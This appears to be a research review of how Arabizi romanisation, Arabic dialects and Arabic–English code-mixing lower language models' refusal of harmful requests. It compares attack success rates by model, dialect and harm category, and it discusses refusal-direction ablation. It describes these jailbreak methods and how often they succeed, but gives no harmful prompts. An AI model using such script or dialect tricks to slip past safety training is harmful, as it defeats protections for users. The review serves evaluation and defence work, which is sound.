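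Newer models are likely to read romanised Arabic better. In *How Well Do LLMs Understand Tunisian Arabic?* (2025), the two best models scored 0.86 and 0.85 for overlap with the correct text when transliterating Tunisian, while two open models scored 0.26 and 0.24. The 7B model in *Jais 3* (2026), a family of Arabic-centred models, scored 93.5 on transliterating Moroccan dialect. These scores measure language skill, not refusals, but they suggest that misunderstanding a request will protect fewer models from misuse in future.

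### Understanding a request without acting on it

A model may be able to understand a prompt but not use that ability when it answers. Bin Safi argues that this is the main problem in her experiment. She showed models a rewritten request with four possible meanings and checked which answer letter each model rated most likely. The wrong options were the most similar requests in the collection. The models wrote nothing, so they had no chance to refuse.

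Qwen3 4B chose the right meaning from four options for 78.5% of the Arabizi requests, where guessing would give 25%. Yet it refused only 5% of Arabizi requests, compared with 94% in Arabic script. The options were in Arabic, so the model may have got some answers right by matching letters by sound. With English options, which rule this out, it scored 56.5%, and four other models scored between 50.5% and 63.0%.

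Models usually did not refuse a request even when they recognised its meaning. Across Arabizi, Hindi and leetspeak, they refused 18.0% of the requests whose meaning they had identified and 8.1% of the rest.

However, choosing from four options is easier than working out a meaning without help. When five models had to rewrite Arabizi in Arabic script, their output's similarity to the correct text ranged from 0.45 to 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. For Hindi, where the conversion follows fixed rules, the similarity was at least 0.85. Bin Safi found that these models, like GPT-4 in the 2024 experiment, sometimes turned a harmful keyword into a harmless phrase. Poor comprehension therefore probably explains more of the fall in Arabizi refusals than the multiple-choice scores indicate.

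A medical study provides clearer evidence that a model can understand a message and still act on it wrongly. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 3,153 WhatsApp messages that pregnant women, mothers and caregivers had sent to a maternal health organisation in India. The models had to sort the messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and those with too little information. The messages were in English, Nepali and five Indian languages, and 56% were romanised. On average, the models performed 8.6% worse on romanised messages.

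People who write in different scripts may also ask about different things. To rule this out, the researchers had GPT-4o translate 453 medical prompts into each language, in both its original script and Latin script. Performance was still an average of 5.4 points lower in Latin script.

Another model then read the reasoning that Qwen3 32B wrote for each prompt and judged whether Qwen3 had understood the prompt. On prompts it was judged to have understood in both versions, Qwen3 scored 74.8% in the original script and 70.9% in Latin letters. If the judge was right, misunderstanding cannot explain the remaining gap of about four points.

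In romanised Hindi, 91.8% of the errors on these prompts came after the model had understood the message. The figure was 30.9% in romanised Telugu, where the model usually erred because it failed to understand the message. Arabizi could fall anywhere in this range, depending on the model and the dialect.

One real message in romanised Hindi asked what to do and what to avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy. GPT-4o described it as a general inquiry but classified it as having too little information. It correctly classified a similar question in Marathi script as a non-emergency.

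This kind of error was typical. The four best models wrongly labelled 12.8% of non-emergencies as having too little information when the messages were in the original script, and 25.2% when they were romanised. But they dismissed fewer emergencies as non-emergencies when the messages were romanised, 15.3% compared with 21.2%. Romanisation made the models' answers more cautious, and the task included a label for unclear cases. A chat model answering an ordinary prompt has no such label, so the study does not show whether a similar effect would lead to more or fewer refusals.

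### Recognising harm and triggering a refusal

Models also classify harmful prompts less accurately in romanised text. In *BanglaShield* (2026), six models labelled Bangla prompts by how dangerous they were. They labelled 47.0% of unsafe prompts as safe when the prompts were in Bangla script and 63.4% when they were in Latin letters. Command A+, the worst affected, mislabelled 87.8% in Latin letters. The task did not require the models to refuse anything, but the error rates still do not separate failures to understand the text from failures to recognise harm.

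Ifebi and colleagues tried to locate the failure inside models with *Minionese*, their benchmark from July 2026. They gave each of its 385 harmful requests a harmless partner with the same sentence structure, then altered every prompt in four ways for each of the 18 languages:

- ordinary translation
- code-switching, which translates only the words that differ between the harmful and harmless versions
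- transliteration, which translates the prompt and then changes its script
- repeated translation, from English into the other language, back, and over again

Ifebi and colleagues ran the resulting 55,440 prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. Transliteration had the highest success rates for several languages with their own scripts, including Korean (98% on Aya), Hindi (99% on Llama) and Arabic. For French, Scottish Gaelic and Yoruba, which normally use Latin letters, the reported rate was 0%. They conclude that vulnerability to transliteration depends on a language's script, not on how much training data it has.

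Aya's 84% figure for Arabic counts misunderstandings as successes. Bin Safi tested the other two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, in Arabizi. Both failed to refuse about 88% of the requests, but Llama answered only 9.5% on topic and Qwen only 4.5%, and just two of these 28 on-topic answers contained specific harmful content. Aya may read Arabizi better than either model, so its share of harmful answers could be higher, but it is probably far below 84%.

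The rates of 0% are also doubtful. Yoruba already uses Latin letters, so transliteration should remove little more than its accents, yet Qwen2.5's success rate for Yoruba was 75% after ordinary translation and 0% after transliteration. French prompts were completely changed into Cyrillic letters, and the models apparently refused every one. Russian, which has its own script, should have been vulnerable, but Qwen2.5's rate for it was 48 points below the English baseline. That is impossible if Yoruba's 0% was 38 points below the same baseline, because English would then be at 38% and Russian would be below zero. An error in the prompts or the scoring seems likely. The Arabic result matches the fall in refusals that other studies found, but the benchmark is poor evidence that changing the script fails to prevent refusals in languages normally written in Latin letters.

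The second half of the study examines the models' internal states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. It builds on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal depends largely on one pattern in these numbers, called the refusal direction. Removing the pattern makes a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

Ifebi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless prompts using only the models' internal states. The classifiers worked well in all but the languages with the least training data. They worked even in languages such as Hindi and Swahili, where the models refused far less often than in English. The researchers infer that the models' internal states represented the harm, but did not align with the refusal direction closely enough to trigger a refusal. The classifiers may instead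 have learned to detect particular words, since the harmful and harmless prompts in each pair differ only in the harmful phrase.

For transliteration, they propose a different failure, in which Latin letters make the internal signal of harm collapse before it can reach the refusal mechanism. This remains a hypothesis, because their main measurements, including the classifiers, all come from ordinary translations, and they report no separate ones for transliterated prompts. They also acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational.

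Bin Safi tested the last step more directly. She found the refusal direction using prompts in Arabic script, then removed it while models answered Arabizi requests they had previously refused. In the three Gemma models with enough refusals to test, this turned 100%, 72% and 45% of refusals into compliance, while removing a random direction had no effect. When these models refuse Arabizi requests, they therefore rely at least partly on the same mechanism as in Arabic script. Since that mechanism evidently still works in Arabizi, most failures to refuse must happen because the request never activates it.

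The 45% figure is for Gemma 3 27B, the model that reads Arabizi best. In leetspeak, which some of the models read well, removing the English refusal direction had even less effect, 29% on one model and 0% on another. Models that read a script well may refuse through an additional mechanism. The results cover only five combinations of model and script, though, and she adjusted the strength of the removal for each model, so the percentages are not strictly comparable.

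### How models represent script

Research from 2026 suggests that models don't store meaning completely separately from spelling, so a refusal learned in Arabic script may not carry over to Arabizi.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, looked for units (small components of a model) that respond mainly to one language. Hindi in its own script and romanised Hindi activated almost entirely different units. Across languages, the overlap between the units for original and romanised text was typically below 0.3, on a scale from 0 (no units shared) to 1 (identical sets). The overlap between romanised text and English was close to 0. The models processed romanised text as something separate from both the original language and English.

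The researchers argue that this is not simply poor comprehension, because larger models translate some romanised languages well. Llama 3 8B scored 0.67 on translating romanised Russian into English, compared with 0.75 from Cyrillic. But for Urdu, which uses a form of the Arabic script, romanisation lowered its score from 0.68 to 0.19, so the argument is much weaker for the language closest to Arabic in spelling. Verma and colleagues also suggest that script changes may get past safety training by sending prompts through different internal components, but they did not test refusals.

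*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) found much more overlap between scripts in Serbian, which people write in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. The two versions of a sentence have no tokens in common, yet the internal features they activated in Gemma models overlapped by 0.58 on average, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. The overlap grew from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest. Changing the script affected the features slightly less than rewording the sentence in the same script.

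The two findings are compatible. Verma and colleagues selected units that respond to one particular language, which are especially likely to track spelling, whereas Karne counted every active feature. Serbian is also an easy case, because its two alphabets match almost letter for letter and both are common in everyday writing. Arabizi has neither advantage. Bin Safi made a similar comparison on rewritten prompts, including Arabizi, and found an overlap with the original script of 0.21 to 0.54, compared with 0.59 to 0.77 for paraphrases in a single script.

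Models also seem to use Latin letters internally when they produce other scripts. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) had models convert words from one script to another, for example from Malayalam to Arabic letters, and decoded what the model would have written at each layer. Latin-letter fragments of the word often appeared before the final version, an effect known as latent romanisation. This effect concerns how models write a known word. Reading an ambiguous spelling is a different task, so the finding does not imply that models should find Arabizi easy.

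Gurgurov and colleagues also compared Hindi and Arabic sentences in both scripts. The two versions of a sentence had similar internal states in the earlier layers and became easier to tell apart in the later ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, five components between layers 20 and 30 largely controlled whether the model answered in Hindi or Latin script. Bin Safi measured the same model's refusal direction at layer 11 of 32. The model therefore seems to choose its output script after the refusal signal forms, so that choice is unlikely to cause missing refusals. The failure more likely happens earlier, when the model interprets the request and classifies it as harmful or harmless.

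## Gulf, Egyptian, Levantine and Moroccan dialect prompts

In the tests by Zbib and colleagues, dialect in Arabic script lowered refusal rates much less than Arabizi did, but refusal rates do not measure how many of the other answers were harmful. Two benchmarks from 2026 count harmful answers instead. For one, a model translated thousands of MSA prompts into five dialects, so the same request can be compared across dialects. For the other, native speakers wrote natural prompts in their own dialects, without matching MSA versions.

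### The same request in MSA and five dialects

The translated set comes from *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark's September 2026 version has 8,270 harmful prompts, each in MSA and in Saudi, Egyptian, Syrian, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic, or 49,620 in total.

Unless a test uses the same requests in every dialect, differences in the results may come from topic rather than dialect. If the Moroccan prompts are mostly about fraud and the MSA prompts mostly about insults, a model may do worse in Moroccan only because it handles fraud badly. Matching the prompts also lets researchers see which individual answers changed, since a model can give harmful answers at the same rate in two dialects but to different requests.

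The researchers gathered prompts from nine existing collections, including AdvBench, and added 100 about defamation. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash converted the translated and dialect prompts into MSA. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 then judged whether each prompt was harmful, and human reviewers settled the models' disagreements and checked the rest. Finally, Gemini translated the approved prompts into the five dialects and revised its drafts. It refused 157 translations at first, but the researchers obtained all but two by trying again or using another model. Dropping the refused prompts would probably have made the benchmark milder, since a translation model is most likely to refuse the worst requests.

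Four open models answered all 49,620 prompts: ALLaM 2 (7B) from Saudi Arabia, Fanar 2 (27B) from Qatar, the Applied Innovation Center's Arabic and English model Karnak 1 (41B), and Alibaba's multilingual Qwen 3.8 (27B). Qwen3Guard labelled each answer safe, unsafe or "controversial", meaning its harmfulness depends on context. The main results count both unsafe and controversial answers, together called "flagged" below, as successful attacks.

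This is a broad definition of success. More than half of the flagged answers from each of the three Arabic models were labelled controversial rather than unsafe. Across MSA and the dialects, the guard flagged 4.4% of ALLaM's answers but labelled only 1.5% unsafe. The figures were 9.2% and 4.2% for Fanar, and 19.8% and 9.1% for Karnak. ALLaM refused about 80% of the prompts, Fanar about 69% and Karnak about 58%, so here too, most answers that were not refusals were not harmful.

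### Measuring the effect of dialect

Abdelnasser and colleagues sort the prompts into 11 named kinds of harm, such as hate speech, privacy violations and violent crime, and a mixed group of 3,503 prompts that fit none of them. For each model and dialect, they calculate the attack success rate in each named category and take the plain average of the 11 rates. The mixed group does not count towards this average. The Dialect Shift is the difference between the averages:

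Dialect Shift = average rate in the dialect − average rate in MSA

A positive shift means that the model gave more flagged answers in the dialect. The researchers use a second measure, the Category-Specific Dialect Deviation, to find categories that changed by more or less than the average:

category deviation = (category's rate in the dialect − its rate in MSA) − Dialect Shift

One example is the intellectual property category, which covers requests for help with infringing copyrights, trademarks or patents, or with obtaining confidential material. The guard flagged 50 of Fanar 2's 166 answers in MSA (30.1%) and 70 of 166 in Saudi Arabic (42.2%), a rise of 20 answers, or 12.0 points. Fanar's average flagged rate over all 11 categories rose from 11.4% to 12.9%, a Dialect Shift of +1.5 points, so the category deviation is 12.0 − 1.5 = +10.5 points.

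Because the prompts are matched, the published counts also show what happened to each request:

| Fanar 2, intellectual property | Flagged in Saudi | Not flagged in Saudi |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in MSA | 36 | 14 |
| Not flagged in MSA | 34 | 82 |

If the Saudi wording made no difference, the 48 prompts whose result changed should split about evenly between the two directions. A split as uneven as 34 to 14 would occur by chance less than once in a hundred tests. Because the researchers made 165 such comparisons, they also set a stricter standard. The rise meets this standard, but the deviation of +10.5 points does not. The evidence that Fanar got worse on intellectual property in Saudi Arabic is therefore stronger than the evidence that it got worse by more than its average.

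A category deviation doesn't measure how safe a model is in that category. The guard flagged about 60% of Karnak's intellectual property answers in MSA and in each of the five dialects. Karnak's deviation for this category is negative in every dialect only because its other categories got worse while this one stayed about the same.

### Results by model

The table gives the average attack success rate over the 11 categories for the three Arabic models.

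| Model | MSA | Saudi | Egyptian | Syrian | Lebanese | Moroccan | Mean Dialect Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4% | 6.2% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 6.4% | 8.3% | −0.8 points |
| Fanar 2 | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 12.7% | 13.6% | 12.5% | +1.5 points |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5% | 24.1% | 24.8% | 25.7% | 26.6% | 25.9% | +3.9 points |

ALLaM's mean shift is not distinguishable from zero, since the plausible range runs from −1.7 to +0.1 points. However, the model was slightly safer in Saudi and Egyptian than in MSA, and both differences are statistically significant on their own. Fanar's mean shift is small but reliably positive, and only its Saudi and Lebanese increases are individually significant. Karnak got worse in all five dialects. The ALLaM and Fanar results are consistent with the refusal rates Zbib and colleagues measured in Egyptian and Levantine.

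The effect also appears in Qwen 3.8, which was not built for Arabic. Its average rate rose from 1.3% in MSA to between 3.4% and 5.9% in the dialects, and all five increases are significant. The rate at least doubled in every dialect, the largest relative increase of the four models. Qwen was still the safest model in most comparisons, and even its highest dialect rate was below ALLaM's rate in MSA.

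The worst dialect varied by model. Fanar and Karnak had their highest rates in Lebanese, and ALLaM in Moroccan. Qwen also did worst in Moroccan when all 8,270 prompts count equally, with 3.6% of answers flagged versus 2.5% to 2.8% in the other dialects. Saudi, the only Gulf dialect tested, produced Karnak's smallest increase.

Moroccan prompts produced Fanar's smallest shift, even though the dialect differs a great deal from MSA. One possible reason is that Fanar misread some of the requests and gave harmless replies, which the benchmark counts as safe.

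The language of the answers also matters, because a guard might classify dialect text differently from MSA. Annotators read 1,440 answers from the three Arabic models, divided equally among prompts in MSA and each dialect, and classified 98.5% of them as MSA. Since the models understood dialect but answered almost entirely in MSA, any difficulty the guard has with dialect can explain little of these models' shifts.

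The sample contained no answers from Qwen 3.8. If Qwen replies in dialect more often, some of its increase could come from how the guard classifies dialect. Among other guards, Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.3% of Qwen's answers in MSA and 0.8% to 3.0% in the dialects, but PolyGuard showed no consistent increase.

### Intellectual property and weapons

Some categories changed a lot in opposite directions, which the averages don't show. Intellectual property and "indiscriminate weapons" (chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons) changed the most.

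| Model | Intellectual property, MSA | Intellectual property, dialects | Weapons, MSA | Weapons, dialects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 22.9% | 28.3% to 40.4% | 19.5% | 7.4% to 14.3% |
| Fanar 2 | 30.1% | 30.7% to 42.2% | 13.0% | 10.4% to 14.7% |
| Karnak 1 | 62.7% | 59.6% to 63.9% | 42.9% | 50.2% to 59.3% |

ALLaM became less safe on intellectual property and safer on weapons in every dialect, and these changes nearly cancel out in its average. Without the weapons category, its mean shift goes from −0.8 points to about zero. In Moroccan, its average rose by 0.9 points, but without intellectual property it would have fallen by about 0.8.

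Karnak showed the reverse pattern. Its rate for intellectual property was already very high and hardly moved, but its rate for weapons rose in every dialect. In Lebanese, the guard flagged 137 of its 231 answers about weapons, compared with 99 in MSA. Karnak's rate also rose for non-violent crime, from 23.2% in MSA to 34.0% in Moroccan, and for privacy, from 7.7% to between 12.1% and 16.0%. Its rate for hate speech stayed close to 7% throughout.

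More than half of Qwen 3.8's mean shift comes from intellectual property prompts, one of eleven equally weighted categories. The model gave flagged answers to 3.0% of these prompts in MSA (5 of 166) and to between 17.5% and 33.1% in the dialects (55 of 166 at the highest). Most of its apparent decline in safety therefore concerns copying and confidential material, which is rarely as dangerous as help with a weapon or a violent crime.

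It is unclear why intellectual property is so sensitive to dialect. Several Arabic models do badly in this category even in MSA. Abdelnasser and colleagues tested three further models on the MSA prompts only, and the guard flagged 54.8% of the older Fanar 1's answers in this category and 69.3% of Jais 2's. Developers may train models on fewer examples of refusing such requests, which would leave the models with less refusal training to carry over to dialect. But this would not explain Qwen's results, because it handled the requests well in MSA.

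Some categories are too small to support any conclusion. ALLaM's rate for suicide and self-harm doubled from 3.6% to 7.3% in both Syrian and Lebanese, but each increase was a net change of only four answers out of 110. Weighting the categories equally makes this worse, because the 116 defamation prompts affect a model's average as much as the 1,046 hate speech prompts. The average is useful for comparing dialects within a model but a poor estimate of how often real users would receive harmful answers.

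### How natural the dialect prompts are

The benchmark's main weakness is that its dialect prompts were machine-translated. Native speakers compared 120 Egyptian translations with their MSA originals and scored them from 1 to 5. The translations averaged 4.98 for preserving the harmful intent and 4.73 for sounding natural. Their lowest average, 4.59, was for authenticity, or how far the text was Egyptian rather than MSA with a few Egyptian words.

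These are good scores, but even a slight lean towards MSA would make the dialect prompts more like the originals than real users' messages are, so the measured shifts could be too small. The Saudi, Syrian, Lebanese and Moroccan translations have had no such audit, though the researchers say one is under way. Before choosing a translation method, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro score 100 sample translations in each dialect. The chosen method averaged 99 out of 100, but Gemini belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the translations and may miss the same errors.

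One of the nine source collections contained Egyptian, Levantine and Saudi prompts by native speakers, and volunteers had written another in a range of dialects. The researchers converted all of these to MSA to create a common starting point, then had Gemini translate them back into dialect. This process was necessary for matching, but it removed the speakers' original wording. The finished prompts also lack most of what makes informal Arabic hard to process, such as inconsistent spelling and the mixing of dialects.

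The evidence for the Gulf is especially narrow because neither benchmark includes Emirati, Kuwaiti or Iraqi prompts. The Iraqi test by Alseelawi and Aljumaily was not designed to measure whether models refuse harmful requests. Saudi Arabia has several dialects, and speakers in Kuwait and the Emirates use some different everyday words. The three Arabic models' shifts in Saudi dialect range from −1.3 to +2.6 points, so even the direction of the effect in a neighbouring dialect is hard to predict.

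### Prompts written by native speakers

The prompts in *ArabicDialectSafety*, published in August 2026, are more natural. Annotators were instructed to write realistic questions in common language, and they wrote them directly in MSA or in Syrian, Egyptian, Algerian, Palestinian or Moroccan Arabic. The researchers gave 500 of the prompts to seven models and used GPT-5.2 to label each answer safe or unsafe.

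| Model | Unsafe answers out of 500 | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 2.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8 | 1.6% |
| Fanar 2 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 1 | 0.2% |

These rates combine MSA and dialect prompts, and the researchers do not report the two separately, so the rates do not isolate the effect of dialect. The 500 prompts follow the balance of a larger test set that is about half MSA, so only about 250 are likely to be in dialect. If the sample kept the test set's proportions, it had about 50 Moroccan prompts and about 20 Algerian ones, too few to measure rates this low.

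The totals do limit how badly the models could have done on dialect prompts. Even if all 23 of GPT-4o-mini's unsafe answers were to dialect prompts, its unsafe rate in dialect would be about 9%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same calculation gives just over 1%. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because the judge tended to miss unsafe answers. Still, a model that routinely complied with plain requests in dialect would have had a higher total unless the judge missed most of its unsafe answers.

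The prompts cover self-harm, harm to others, harassment, bullying, hate speech, fraud and adult content. They have no category for intellectual property or for weapons of mass harm, where the translated benchmark found its biggest changes. A model like Qwen 3.8, whose refusals weaken mainly on intellectual property, could look almost unaffected by dialect in this test.

Fanar 2's results also differ between the benchmarks. It gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the native speakers' prompts, whereas the guard in the translated benchmark labelled 4.2% of its answers unsafe and a further 5.0% controversial. The benchmarks use different scoring methods and different kinds of prompts. The translated set includes some prompts that people wrote to get past safety filters, while the native speakers were asked to write what an ordinary person might type.

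### Commercial models in MSA

A model's results in MSA are a baseline for judging its results in dialect. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models in ten languages on two lists of harmful requests, AdvBench and the shorter but broader HarmBench (200 requests). The table shows the results in English and Arabic (presumably MSA) for requests with no jailbreak technique added.

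| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, Arabic | AdvBench, English | AdvBench, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0.38% | 0.19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 19.0% | 1.73% | 4.23% |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 each gave an unsafe answer to one of the 520 AdvBench requests in Arabic. In a 2024 experiment by Al Ghanim and colleagues, the older GPT-4 gave 13 unsafe answers to the same requests in MSA, but that experiment used human judges and different translations. Neither GPT-4o nor Claude Sonnet 4 was clearly less safe in Arabic than in English, whereas Llama 3.1 8B gave two to three times as many unsafe answers in Arabic.

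Llama's unsafe rate also varied widely with the choice of prompts. In Arabic, it was 19.0% on HarmBench, 4.2% on AdvBench and 2.0% on the mix of MSA and dialect prompts in *ArabicDialectSafety*. The 2.0% rate does not show that dialect made the model safer, because only a matched test can separate the effect of dialect from the difficulty of the requests.

Developers' own reports can help with newer models, but they may not separate Arabic from other languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a test of single harmful requests in Arabic and six other languages. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a service gives a model), 94.67% of the model's answers were harmless. On claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, 99.53% were harmless. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the failed answers discouraged drug use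 but still contained practical detail.

The card does not name a variety of Arabic and gives only the combined rate for all seven languages, so a higher rate in Arabic would not show. If Arabic made up a seventh of the prompts, Fable 5.1 could have given harmful answers to 10% of the Arabic prompts and about 4.6% of the others and still had the same combined rate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the model's successor on November 9.

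### How often switching to dialect works

The Dialect Shift is a net figure, so it does not show how often a user who failed in MSA would succeed by switching to a dialect. The counts that Abdelnasser and colleagues publish make it possible to work this out. Adding them up over the 11 named categories gives these ranges for the five dialects:

| Model | Not flagged in MSA, but flagged in the dialect | Flagged in MSA, but not in the dialect |
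|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 2% to 4% | 63% to 69% |
| Fanar 2 | 4% to 6% | 37% to 46% |
| Karnak 1 | 9% to 13% | 29% to 34% |

The middle column shows the share of prompts with no flagged answer in MSA that drew one in a given dialect. Even with Karnak, the weakest of the three models, switching to dialect failed at least 87% of the time, and many of the flagged answers were flagged only as controversial. Switching could also backfire, since about two thirds of the prompts that drew a flagged answer from ALLaM in MSA did not draw one in dialect.

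Much of this change may have little to do with dialect. Any rewording changes some answers, and the benchmark has only one MSA version of each prompt, so there is no way to tell how many answers would have changed if the request had been rephrased in MSA. Trying all five dialects would succeed more often than the table suggests, but trying five MSA wordings might work just as well. The specialists in the study by Abed and colleagues got past newer commercial models by rewording requests in MSA alone.

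Dialect in Arabic script is therefore not a dependable bypass for the models in these tests. It modestly weakens some of them and has no clear overall effect on others, and the choice of model matters far more. In MSA, the average rate of flagged answers ranges from 1.3% for Qwen 3.8 to 26.1% for Jais 2, while the largest shift that dialect caused in any model was 5.1 points. The bigger risk is that dialect has a large effect in a single category. A developer who tested Qwen 3.8 only in MSA would see flagged answers to 3% of intellectual property prompts and miss that the rate reaches 33% in one of the dialects.

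## Mixing Arabic with English

Many Arabic speakers use English words in Arabic sentences, so chat models will often receive requests that mix the two languages. Whether this weakens refusals is less clear than for Arabizi or dialect. Only one study reports separate results for such mixed prompts. It found large increases in harmful answers on two of three small models, but it compared the mixed prompts with English ones, so the Arabic itself may have caused the increases. In tests on other languages, some with much newer models, adding English changed little or even helped models refuse.

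### Natural and artificial mixing

*A Survey of Code-switched Arabic NLP* (Hamed, Sabty and colleagues, 2025) describes four places where a speaker can change language: between sentences, at a short tag such as "okay", in the middle of a sentence, or inside a word. Changes inside a word suit Arabic well because its article and many of its grammatical markers attach directly to the next word. One of the survey's examples puts the Arabic article on the English word "models" and an Arabic verb prefix on "evaluate". Speakers in Egypt, Jordan, Palestine, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates mostly mix in English, while those in Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia and Lebanon also use French.

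People may mix languages less when they write than when they talk. Hamed and colleagues point out that switching between Arabic and Latin script is awkward, especially inside a word, and that some people avoid this by typing the whole message in Arabizi. A natural message that mixes Arabic and English can therefore be entirely in Latin letters.

Most experiments use mixtures that software produced to a fixed recipe. Here is the lentil soup sentence in several forms:

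| Kind of mixing | "I want the lentil soup recipe now" | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, two scripts | عايز recipe لشوربة العدس دلوقتي | Egyptian speakers |
| Natural, Latin letters only | 3ayez el recipe beta3 shorbet el 3ads delwa2ty | Egyptian speakers |
| Arabic grammar, about 40% English words | أريد recipe حساء العدس now | Experiments |
| English sentence, key words translated | I want the عدس حساء وصفة now | Experiments |
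| Many languages at once | I want la ricetta حساء 렌즈콩 sasa | Experiments |
| Two dialects, no English | عايز وصفة شوربة العدس هلق | Egyptian "want", Levantine "now" |

The artificial versions can be very odd. In the fourth row, the Arabic words keep the English order, which is backwards in Arabic. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 327 code-switching studies, reports that people judged only 60% to 65% of machine-made mixed text acceptable.

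### English words in Arabic sentences

Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) report separate results for Arabic in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*. They tested ten languages, each mixed with English. The Arabic prompts used Arabic grammar and about 60% Arabic words, with the rest in English. One set of prompts covered general topics such as corruption, extremism and violence. A smaller set covered local sensitivities, such as religious marginalisation in Arab societies. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was harmful.

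| Harmful answers, Arabic set | General, English | General, mixed | Local, English | Local, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4B | 5.4% | 70.0% | 30.0% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% | 42.2% | 77.1% | 91.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.2% | 77.1% | 70.0% | 81.1% |

The baseline appears to be the English original, so the mixed version differs from it both in being mostly Arabic and in combining two languages. Without an all-Arabic version, the study cannot separate these effects. Arabic alone could account for Llama's whole increase of about 10 points on the general prompts, since Atil and colleagues found a 13-point gap between unmixed English and Arabic on one of their lists.

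The rates for phi-4B and Mistral rose by more than 60 points. Arabic's distance from English does not seem to be the reason, because German, a close relative of English, raised phi-4B's rate even more, from 8.1% to 84.3%.

There are also two reasons to treat these numbers with caution. The English rates on the general Arabic set match whole numbers of answers out of 74 (4, 24 and 12), but the mixed rates do not, so the mixed results must come from a different number of prompts or from an average over several runs. The judge's definition of harm was also broad, covering answers that violated norms of safety, cultural respect or neutrality, which may explain why Llama failed on 77% of the local prompts in plain English.

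Banerjee and colleagues suggest that mixing languages weakens the influence of words that signal harm. They estimated how much each word of a prompt influenced the model's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one Hindi–English example about damage to historical sites, the word for the damage scored 0.92 in the English prompt and 0.33 in the mixed one. Two words that stayed in English also lost influence, falling from 0.87 to 0.41 and from 0.79 to 0.28. If this pattern is general, a model may not react to a revealing word even when it stays in English.

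To compare prompts of different lengths, they rank the words by influence and calculate how far each one falls:

drift = (1 ÷ rank in the English prompt) − (1 ÷ rank in the mixed prompt)

A word that drops from first place to fourth has a drift of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. In the Hindi and Bengali prompts that drew harmful answers only when mixed, words that signal harm were among those that lost influence. This loss of influence may result from the failure rather than cause it, because the scores measure influence on the answer the model gave, and a refusal depends on different words from a compliant answer. The Hindi example was also in Latin letters, so both the script and the language had changed.

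### Translating only the harmful words

In *Minionese*, Ifebi and colleagues did the reverse, putting foreign words into English sentences. They translated only the words that differ between each harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart. For example, one harmless prompt asks for a letter "encouraging peace and support toward" a group, and the mixed version translates only those five words.

Code-switching targets the part of the prompt that a refusal is most likely to depend on. Ifebi and colleagues found that it had moderate to high success rates across languages with very different amounts of training data, and they call it the most broadly applicable attack in their benchmark. Its success rate was 82% for Yoruba and 85% for Zulu on Llama 3.1 8B, and 62% for both on Aya Expanse 8B.

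The paper's discussion of code-switching gives no figure for Arabic. But transliteration was the most successful of the four alterations for Arabic, so code-switched Arabic should have scored below the 84% that transliterated Arabic reached on Aya.

Because *Minionese* counts misunderstandings as successes, its code-switching rates may be even harder to interpret than its transliteration rates. A model that cannot understand the translated words is left with an ordinary English request to write a letter to a group, and may write a friendly one. The high rates for Yoruba and Zulu could include many such answers. The problem should be smaller for Arabic, which these models handle much better, but word-by-word translation can also choose the wrong sense of an Arabic word and make the request harmless.

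Ifebi and colleagues propose that code-switching disrupts how a model identifies a prompt's language, which then affects how it processes the request. They leave testing this to future work.

### Up to ten languages in one prompt

*Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024) describes an older and more extreme test that also includes Arabic. It started from 315 harmful prompts that already existed in English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. GPT-4o then combined the versions of each prompt into one, which contained about eight languages on average. English made up 20.9% of the text, and every other language, including Arabic, between 7.5% and 10.4%.

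| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, mixed | Understood, English | Understood, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.4% | 29.5% | 94.2% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 26.0% | 89.1% | 67.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3% | 3.2% | 95.4% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.3% | 33.6% | 97.2% | 78.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 20.5% | 46.7% | 90.2% | 85.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.1% | 43.2% | 91.1% | 70.2% |

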